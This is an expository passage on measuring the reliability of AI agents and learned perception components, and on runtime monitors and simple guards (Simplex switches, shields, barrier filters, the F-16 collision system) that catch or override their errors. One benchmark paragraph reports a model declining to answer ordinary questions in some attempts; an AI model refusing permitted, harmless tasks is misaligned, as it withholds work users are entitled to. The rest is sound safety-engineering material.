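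- **Predictability** compares an agent's success with its own confidence, which it rated from 0 to 100 after each task.
- **Safety** is 1 minus the share of tasks in which the agent broke a constraint, multiplied by the average severity of the violations. Another language model judged both.

The study's online results include Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, a much older and smaller model. In the table, "outcome consistency" is the part of the consistency score that covers success and failure.

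| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed about four attempts in five, but its outcome consistency is close to GPT-5.5's because it mostly failed the same tasks each time. Its robustness is the highest of the three because it kept nearly all of its few successes when conditions changed. It also broke a constraint in 64% of tasks, which neither score measures. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: GAIA* lists two agents that both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, though their accuracies are 12.9% and 68.5%.

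Five attempts per task also make the scores somewhat too high. An agent with even odds of success on every task should score 0, but five attempts can never split evenly, and its score would average 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency depends heavily on the type of task. According to Princeton HAL, GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but on GAIA they have hardly improved at identifying which of their answers are wrong, so a user who knew only that 80% of answers were right would still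 have to check all of them.

High consistency is not always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm, for example, wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out measures that conflict with a system's purpose.

### The arithmetic of repeated success

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how reliably they repeat a success on the same task. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at any task and the attempts are independent, its probability of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but on a randomly chosen task it has a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

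*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured where real models fall in between. The test has 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variations. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 attempts in total.

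The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The results for Gemini 4 Carbon show where the losses come from. The last column gives the result expected from its single-attempt accuracy if all attempts were independent.

| What has to be right | Measured | If independent |
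|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one question | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Four attempts at one question | 93.8% | 83.5% |
| Four attempts at each of four related questions | 80.5% | 48.7% |

Repeating a question lowers the model's score by less than two percentage points, because a model that answers it correctly once will usually do so again. Most of the loss comes from the variations. If the four questions in a family were independent, the measured 93.8% would give 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, which is close to the actual 80.5%. So failing one question is only weak evidence that the model will fail the others in its family, even though they test the same skill. A tester limited to four attempts would therefore learn more from four variations than from one question asked four times.

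Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning before answering helped much less with these errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

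The scores don't predict how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Human volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether one person would be right 16 times in a row. Refusals also counted as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

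### Comparing answers during use

A system can also run such comparisons while it works. A program might ask a language model the same question three times and accept the majority answer. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If the model gives the same wrong answer every time to one question in ten, the error rate stays at 10%, the program never detects a disagreement, and the amount of computation triples.

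Rewording the question between attempts should help more, because failures within a family are only weakly linked. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with only one question and got the other three right in all six attempts. Different models can still fail the same question, which limits the value of comparing their answers. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variation of one spatial puzzle.

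Comparing the detector's outputs on consecutive frames tests its consistency, because the frames show nearly the same scene with slightly different pixels. If the computation is deterministic, rerunning it on the same frame only repeats the first output. At 100 kilometres an hour and 30 frames a second, the distance to a stationary object shrinks by about 0.9 metres per frame. If the detector reports a person at 40 metres in one frame and an empty road in the next, or keeps changing how it classifies an object, the system can detect that something is wrong. An Uber test car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian before the car killed her in 2018.

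The system then has to decide which report to act on. Assuming the person is still there is the cautious choice, but it makes the car brake for more objects that don't exist. Waiting for two more frames to confirm a report avoids some of this needless braking, but takes a fifteenth of a second, during which the car travels almost two metres.

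## Monitors that detect trouble during operation

A monitor can make several checks while the car is driving, such as comparing successive frames. Each check can use only the run so far, which is enough to settle some claims but not others.

### What a run can reveal

A car might be required to stay at least 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead at all times. If the car violates this requirement, there is a first moment when the gap is too small, and nothing later can undo the violation. Computer scientists call any requirement of this kind a safety property. A monitor can report a violation when it happens, but it cannot confirm that the property will always hold, because the car might violate it in the next second.

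A safety property in this formal sense need not concern harm. "The dashboard light never blinks more than twice a second" is a safety property, even if violating it hurts nobody. "If the driver collapses, the car eventually stops" is not one, although it matters a great deal to people. However long the car has kept going, it might still stop later, so a monitor can never report a violation. With a deadline of 15 seconds, the monitor can report a violation if the car has not stopped by then.

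A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite sequence of further events would confirm or refute it. For example, "the car eventually stops" is monitorable because the car stopping would confirm it. No finite run can confirm or refute "the camera recalibrates infinitely many times", so that property is not monitorable.

One run is not enough to determine a failure rate. A detector that fails on one frame in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 frames, so neither a single failure nor a clean run of that length is enough to show whether the claimed rate is correct.

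Even when a property is monitorable, the monitor needs information about what is happening. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, point out that many systems can measure the state they need to check, but a perception system has no correct answer to compare its output with during operation. A monitor therefore cannot directly observe that the detector has missed a person, reported an object that isn't there, or got an object's type or size wrong. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement with another sensor, a physically impossible output, a sudden change between frames or unusual activity inside the network. It also has to be quick, because a car keeps moving until the monitor responds.

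### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest monitor checks whether the system is within its operational design domain. For the example car, it reads the speedometer, looks up the car's position on a map, checks the weather sensors, and raises an alarm if the car is going too fast, is in a town or is in snow. These are explicit rules, so engineers can verify the monitor by conventional methods.

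In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with permitted ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The stated domain also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor cannot check this because the picture data contains no weather information. The car has a similar problem with snow, which a thermometer can rule out at 20°C but not near freezing.

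A detector can also fail in permitted conditions, as with the person carrying an umbrella at dusk.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Dario and colleagues used a basic version:

1. For every training picture, compute the brightness, the colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges.
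2. For each of these four quantities, find the range that contains all but the most extreme values.
3. During operation, compute the same quantities for each new picture, and raise an alarm if any is out of range.

This can catch a foggy or noisy picture, but probably not a horse-drawn carriage in good light.

More ambitious methods use the network itself. A classifier usually gives each category a score, and the scores add up to 1. A monitor can raise an alarm when the highest score is low. However, networks can also give high scores to inputs that fit none of their categories. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with scores of at least 0.95.

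Another method measures how far the network's internal values are from those in training, accounting for how the values vary together. If two neurons normally rise and fall together, a high value in one and a low value in the other is suspicious, even if each value is normal by itself.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both methods share a flaw that better tuning cannot remove. A network learns only the features that separate its training categories, and these may not separate familiar things from unfamiliar ones. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one or the other. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based monitor could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The monitor scored 0.537, where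 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

In tests on 14 image networks, confidence-based monitors set to accept 95% of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar ones. Larger networks did better, but progress was slow on the hardest comparisons. Adding an "anything else" category helped only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar things that came later. Developers can rarely know in advance which unfamiliar things a system will meet on the road.

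### Comparing activations with those in training

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons are active when the network is right. Their monitor works as follows:

1. After training, run the training pictures through the network again. For each one it classifies correctly, record which neurons in a late layer are on (positive) or off.
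2. Store these patterns separately for each category, and add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most a chosen number of neurons.
3. During operation, look up each new pattern in the set for the category the network has chosen, and raise an alarm if it is not there.

Suppose the stored patterns for "car" are 1100 and 1110, and the monitor tolerates one difference. If the network classifies a new picture as a car with the pattern 1101, the monitor accepts it. If the pattern is 0011, the monitor raises an alarm, because it differs from the stored patterns in four and three places. The alarm means that no similar pattern led to this answer in training, but the answer may still be right.

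The results for handwritten digits show the effect of the tolerance. The network's error rate and the published percentages correspond to 119 errors in 10,000 pictures.

| Differences tolerated | Alarms | Alarms that were real errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (11%) | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (22%) | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (32%) | 16% |

When a monitor tolerates more differences, each alarm is more likely to signal a real error, but the monitor misses more errors. In a test on stop signs, 54.5% of alarms signaled real errors when the monitor tolerated three differences. That figure is probably based on only 11 alarms, since the published percentages fit a set of 240 pictures.

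A related monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron instead of on-off patterns. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe how these ranges can make a proof possible for a network too large to verify whole. A verifier analyses only the last layers and proves that no combination of values within the ranges leads to an unsafe output. During operation, the monitor checks that the values stay within the ranges. The proof doesn't show that the earlier layers process the image correctly. If they turn a pedestrian into values that normally represent an empty road, the proof still holds and the monitor raises no alarm.

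*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check to address this gap. The check discards an answer if the meaningful features that the network's answers normally depend on are absent inside the network, even when the picture looks ordinary and the network's confidence is high.

### Checking outputs over time

Temporal logic is a notation for exact statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "within the next three frames". One useful rule for the detector is:

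always (person in mid-picture → person reported again within 3 frames).

A person in the middle of the picture cannot normally leave it within a tenth of a second, so at 30 frames a second it is suspicious if the detector loses such a person for three frames. To check for this, the monitor starts a three-frame countdown whenever the detector reports a person in mid-picture, restarts it at each further report, and raises an alarm if three frames pass without one. The monitor needs no access to the network or the correct answer, but it misses anyone the detector never reports.

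Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a tool called PerceMon that checks rules about the positions, types and confidence scores of detected objects. It slows down sharply as the number of objects in a frame grows. Another monitor they describe records where objects of each size appear in the training pictures, and raises an alarm if the detector reports an object in a place or at a size that never occurred in those pictures.

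Some temporal logics give a margin as well as a verdict. If the gap must stay above 10 metres and has so far been 31, 24 and 18 metres, the margin is 8 metres. A shrinking margin can warn of trouble before any violation, especially if the monitor also predicts the next few seconds. The monitor then also needs an estimate of how reliable the prediction is.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a limit on the next one. Say a program predicts the smallest gap over the coming five seconds. Engineers take one prediction from each of nine drives and measure how much too high it was, in metres:

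−0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6, 3.0.

They want a limit that the next error will stay within with a probability of at least 80%, so they choose the eighth smallest value, 1.6. If the new drive is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to hold any rank when all ten errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It exceeds 1.6 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%.

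The monitor therefore raises an alarm whenever the predicted smallest gap is below 10 + 1.6 = 11.6 metres. For a new drive, the chance that the monitor raises no alarm and the gap then falls below 10 metres is at most 20%. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a similar 2023 method for temporal-logic rules in general.

With n past cases and a tolerated error probability of α, the limit is the k-th smallest error, where

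k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. The next error is within this limit with a probability of at least 1 − α, however bad the prediction program is. A bad program simply gets a wide limit. If k is larger than n, there are too few cases to set any limit, so a tolerated probability of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 past cases.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. Nine summer drives followed by a winter drive are not exchangeable, and neither are thousands of frames from one drive followed by a frame from another.

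The guarantee also holds only on average. If 90% of drives are by day and 10% by night, a method that stays within its limit on 85% of day drives and 35% of night drives still reaches 80% overall. For the detector, a limit on distance errors also does not cover pedestrians it misses completely.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the technique to rules whose basic conditions come from a network's internal summary of what it perceives rather than from a list of objects. In a simulated navigation task, conformal calibration made the monitor more cautious about missing events but did not greatly change its overall agreement with the truth.

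### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A monitor is useful if it catches wrong answers, and catching unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which moderately brightening the test pictures lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures as unfamiliar would discard about four right answers for every wrong one, and if it accepted all the familiar pictures, it would miss the network's errors on 6.3% of them.

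Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect unfamiliar-input monitor, using the known origin of each picture. They tested it with two types of network on 27 datasets, which contained new kinds of object, altered pictures or deliberate attacks. The monitor did best on new kinds of object, but even there it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. The ranking of six real monitors changed when they were judged by the errors they caught instead of the unfamiliar inputs they recognised.

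Even these results probably overstate how useful the perfect monitor would be, because unfamiliar inputs were so common in the tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar input and nothing else would catch 94% of the errors if half of all inputs were unfamiliar, but only 14% if 1% were.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, found a similar gap for missed people. Their object detector detected 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. They added monitors that reject doubtful pictures, each set to reject about 5% of the good ones, and measured the share of people detected in the remaining pictures. Three common monitors for unfamiliar inputs raised that share only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, hardly better than rejecting pictures at random.

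Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor raised the share to 84.5%. They trained it on pictures labelled by whether the detector had missed someone. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose image network and treats a large difference as a warning. A more ordinary classifier given the same labels and both networks' internal values reached 83.7%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the labels and the second network. The benefit was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and they have not yet studied the delay this causes.

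Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the same runway detector, using 2,212 simulated pictures. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them by a strict standard. One of the three, the activation monitor, stored ranges of neuron values.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected | Share of alarms that were real | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 20.2% |
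| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

The first two columns of percentages are shares of all pictures, and the last two are calculated from them. Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other. But the monitors also rejected so many good pictures that the error rate among the accepted ones fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. An aircraft would have far fewer pictures to rely on, and Dario and colleagues accept that this loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

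Adding noise to the pictures changed the balance between the monitors. At the mildest noise level, the unfamiliar-picture monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every picture, even though the detector got 68% of the pictures right. At the heaviest level, the detector was wrong on 82% of pictures, and the activation monitor caught only about one error in 17. Noise disturbs the network's internal values, so a monitor that depends on those values can fail at the same time as the network.

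### Why most alarms are false

The runway detector was wrong on one picture in five. Errors in a system fit for use are much rarer, which makes the false-alarm problem worse.

Suppose the car's detector is wrong on one frame in 10,000. A monitor catches 95% of the wrong frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones, which would be an excellent result by the standards of these studies. In a million frames:

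- 100 frames are wrong, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 frames are good, and the monitor raises an alarm on 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. At 30 frames a second, a million frames is a little over nine hours of driving, with a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. If the detector were wrong on one frame in five, 96% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Test sets on which the detector makes many errors therefore make monitors look much more useful than they would be on the road.

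At least half of the alarms would be real only if the monitor raised a false alarm on at most about one good frame in 10,500. Waiting for alarms on three frames in a row could bring the rate closer to this. If false alarms were independent, it would cut their rate from one in 100 to one in a million, but low sun can cause a long run of them. The monitor would also miss errors that last only one or two frames.

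Zimmermann and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because so many alarms are false. A system that responds automatically doesn't have this problem, but whether this many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does after each one.

### Evidence for the monitor itself

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that run-time checks make a system more complex and can introduce failures of their own. A monitor therefore needs evidence before use, like any other part that the safety argument relies on.

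The monitor's false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the share of errors it catches, because ordinary driving supplies plenty of good frames. By the earlier 3/p rule, showing that false alarms affect at most one good frame in 10,500 takes about 31,500 independent good frames without a false alarm. Measuring the share of errors caught requires a sample of errors. If one frame in 10,000 is wrong, collecting 100 natural errors takes about a million frames, and somebody has to find the errors among them.

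*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that nobody can justify an absolute detection rate for the more advanced monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, because there is no representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs. Developers can compare these monitors on particular datasets, but a monitor that recognises 90% of the unfamiliar images in one dataset may do much worse on another.

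The effectiveness of simple checks is easier to quantify. The same paper gives the example of a component intended only for use in Germany. If half of all uses outside the intended conditions happen abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those, then it detects at least 49.5% of all uses outside the intended conditions. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumption that half of them happen abroad, but engineers can examine that assumption.

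Developers should use separate data to set the alarm threshold and to evaluate the monitor. Dario and colleagues also kept all pictures of any one runway in the same part of their data, because those pictures are so alike that splitting them would have made the results look too good.

Assuming that a neuron's values follow a bell curve, with 99.7% of them within three standard deviations of the average, can also mislead. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend Chebyshev's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution with a finite spread. It guarantees only that at least 89% of values lie within three standard deviations, and a guarantee of 99.7% would need about 18. A monitor with limits that wide would rarely raise a false alarm but would miss most errors.

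Engineers also need to know how long the monitor's delay can be in the worst case and whether the monitor is likely to fail at the same time as the component it checks. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down the conditions each learned component depends on, such as sensor quality and response time, and having the component report "unknown" when one of them is not met. Developers can then monitor these conditions and deliberately violate them in tests.

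Good results on recordings do not yet show that a monitor makes driving safer. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) evaluates monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning, but only on recorded cases in which the alarms had no effect on the car. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a monitor that compares different perception models with one that looks for unfamiliar scenes. Its first evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately, and measurements on public roads are still to come. Such tests also have to include the car's response to each alarm, since needless hard braking is itself dangerous.

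## Guards that override a learned component

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if something responds to it. In a car, the driver may respond too slowly, so engineers often add a guard that automatically overrides unsafe actions. The guard can be far simpler than the component it checks because it only has to avoid collisions and doesn't have to drive well.

### A simple program in reserve

The idea also works for ordinary software. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody has verified and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. It runs the fast program, then checks that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the company uses the slow program. The combined system is usually fast, and it always sorts the list correctly, whatever faults the fast program has.

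Sha (2001) applied this idea to control systems in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha proposed relying on one simple part, and questioned many engineers' belief that building software in several different ways made it robust. The design, called the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller that normally operates the machine, a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

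Engineers still use this pattern for learned components. Zheng and colleagues include a Simplex layer in their plan for machines that contain large AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby note that F3269-17, a guideline for unmanned aircraft from the standards body ASTM, endorses guarding learned components with conventional ones.

When a learned component controls a machine, the switch has to act while the fallback can still succeed, because a car cannot undo a second of acceleration the way a program can discard a badly sorted list.

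### When the switch has to act

For the cruise control, the simplest fallback is full braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour, slightly above its intended limit) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres.

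If the switch activates only when the gap is 89 metres, even a perfect fallback will fail. The threshold has to be higher than 90 metres because the switch doesn't check continuously. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller could be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car may be 3 metres closer and moving slightly faster by the next check. The threshold therefore has to be about 94 metres, plus an allowance for errors in the measured gap and speed.

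The threshold also depends on assumptions about the road and the other traffic. This table shows the distance needed at 30 metres per second, without the allowance for the time between checks.

| What is ahead | Car's own braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle, dry road | 6 m/s² | 90 m |
| Stationary obstacle, wet road | 5 m/s² | 105 m |
| Vehicle at 25 m/s that may brake at 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 38 m |
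| Vehicle at 30 m/s that may brake at 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 15 m |
| Vehicle at 30 m/s that may brake at 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 34 m |

If engineers choose the dry-road threshold and the road is wet, the car hits the obstacle at about 44 kilometres an hour. If they always choose the most cautious threshold, the guard brakes for traffic that the learned controller was handling well.

A guard can also intervene needlessly when the learned controller drives close to the threshold. For example, a controller that brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops 3 metres behind a queue triggers the dry-road guard. At 15 metres per second, the car is 25.5 metres from the queue and the threshold is 26.25 metres, so the guard brakes fully although the car would have stopped safely. A controller that brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops 5 metres behind the queue never triggers this guard. Developers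 therefore have to design the guard and the learned controller together.

### Blocking or adjusting single actions

A Simplex switch gives the fallback control of the whole machine, while other guards leave the learned component in control and override only its unsafe actions. A shield, for example, blocks those actions. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Without a shield, the system would have to crash to learn which actions cause crashes.

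To build a shield, engineers need a simplified model with a limited number of states to represent the machine. Suppose a model of a car measures the gap to a stationary obstacle in whole cells and the speed in cells per step. In each step the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1. It then moves at the new speed.

1. Mark every state with a gap of zero or less as lost.
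2. Mark a state as lost if every available action leads to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. During training and operation, block every action that leads to a lost state.

A car with a gap of 3 and a speed of 3 is in a lost state because it can no longer avoid a crash. Braking leaves a gap of 1 and a speed of 2, and braking again uses up the last cell. The shield therefore blocks acceleration at a gap of 6 and a speed of 2, because that leads to the lost state. It permits holding the speed, which leaves a gap of 4 and enough room to brake. If the car does not start in a lost state, the shield always permits at least one action.

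The learned controller can choose freely among the permitted actions, so it can still learn to drive smoothly or save fuel. However, a controller trained behind a shield may never have learned to brake in time on its own, in which case it also needs the shield during use. The guarantee holds only if the simplified model is conservative. The table of states also grows quickly with the number of quantities it covers.

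A control barrier filter works with continuous quantities and adjusts the command instead of blocking it. It uses a formula much like the barrier certificate that proves a closed loop safe for unlimited time. For a stationary obstacle, and ignoring the brake delay, let

h = d − v² / 12,

where d is the gap in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. Since v²/12 is the distance the car needs to stop at 6 metres per second squared, h is the distance it has to spare. The car is safe as long as h never falls below zero.

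The filter limits how fast h may shrink, for example to half its current value per second. With acceleration a, h changes at a rate of −v − va/6, so the limit requires

a ≤ 3h/v − 6.

If the learned command meets this condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that meets the condition. The table shows the result at 30 metres per second when the learned controller wrongly commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

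| Gap | Distance to spare (h) | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 125 m | +6.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 150 m | 75 m | +1.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 120 m | 45 m | −1.5 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |
| 100 m | 25 m | −3.5 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

A Simplex switch in the same idealised car would allow the acceleration until the gap was close to 75 metres, then brake fully. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, and it never requires more braking than the car can deliver. If engineers let h shrink twice as fast, the filter permits the acceleration at 120 metres and requires only slight braking at 100. Both methods depend on correct values for the gap and the car's braking ability.

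### The F-16 ground-collision system

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with a guard that takes control at the last moment. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, this guard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control.

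The designers ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, so it must not, for example, exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, combat manoeuvres or close formations. Third, it must prevent collisions. Ranking non-interference above collision prevention makes sense because pilots can override the system, and they would have good reason to do so if it kept interrupting them.

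In 103 test flights, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/p rule, this supports a claim of at most one failure in about 560 activations with 95% confidence, if the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in service, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In one case, a student lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet before the system pulled it up.

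This is good evidence that a simple guard can take control of a fast machine at the last moment and save lives. It is weaker evidence about learned components, because the system guards human pilots, who rarely fly towards the ground unless they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. A learned controller might approach the threshold far more often or in ways the designers did not expect. The counts also cover only successes, so estimating the system's failure rate would require counts of the crashes it failed to prevent and its needless recoveries.

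The task also suits a guard unusually well because mountains don't move and engineers can map them in advance. Avoiding other aircraft has proved harder. The laboratory developed a combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft, and flew it successfully in 2017. According to the laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the Air Force could not put the system into service without a suitable fast, encrypted data link for sharing aircraft positions.

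### What the guard relies on to perceive the world

The same difficulty leads Bloomfield and Rushby to distinguish two classes of guarded system. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard uses no machine learning to perceive its surroundings or choose its actions, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on machine learning, typically for perception.

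One example of an assured guard is a system that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a permitted volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system determines the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back at the boundary. The guard works however badly the learned component flies the aircraft. Engineers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

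The example car has no such boundary. Its guard can use simple physics to calculate the stopping distance, but it also needs the positions of other vehicles and people. If it gets these from the learned detector and the detector misses a pedestrian, the calculation will be correct but leave out the pedestrian. Proving the guard's code correct doesn't prevent this, because the fault is in its input.

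Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements of guards. In the table, a backup guard has its own conventional perception system, while an action guard checks planned actions against a learned system's representation of the road.

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and actions, no guard | No |
| With a backup guard | Yes, if the guard detects the relevant hazards and its response is acceptable |
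| With an action guard | No, because errors in perception mislead the guard too |
| With both guards | Yes, and the backup has to act less often |
| With an action guard and several different perception systems that build one shared picture | Only weakly |
| The same, plus a backup guard | Yes, with some evidence that the backup will rarely act |

Nuclear power stations use a similar series of layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if it leaves those bounds. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The other two are still useful because they make disruptive and expensive shutdowns rare.

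### Multiplying the probabilities

A simple guard also makes it easier to calculate how safe the whole system is. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is simple enough to be possibly perfect, meaning it may have no fault that could cause a critical failure.

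The problem arose at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Engineers required that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A second, hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and it was simple enough that engineers might argue its design had no faults.

The argument for combining the two figures has four steps:

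1. The system is safe if A works or if B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
3. B either has a fault or does not, and this is the same on every demand. A failure of A on one particular demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied to give an upper limit.

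If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

About 3,000 failure-free test demands could support the first figure, while showing by testing that the whole system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands would take about 300,000. The second figure is a degree of confidence, which can come from a proof, an examination of the design and tests without failure. A valid proof alone does not make B perfect, because the specification might be wrong. If a test ever reveals a fault in B, the claim that B is perfect is false, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole channel must be replaced.

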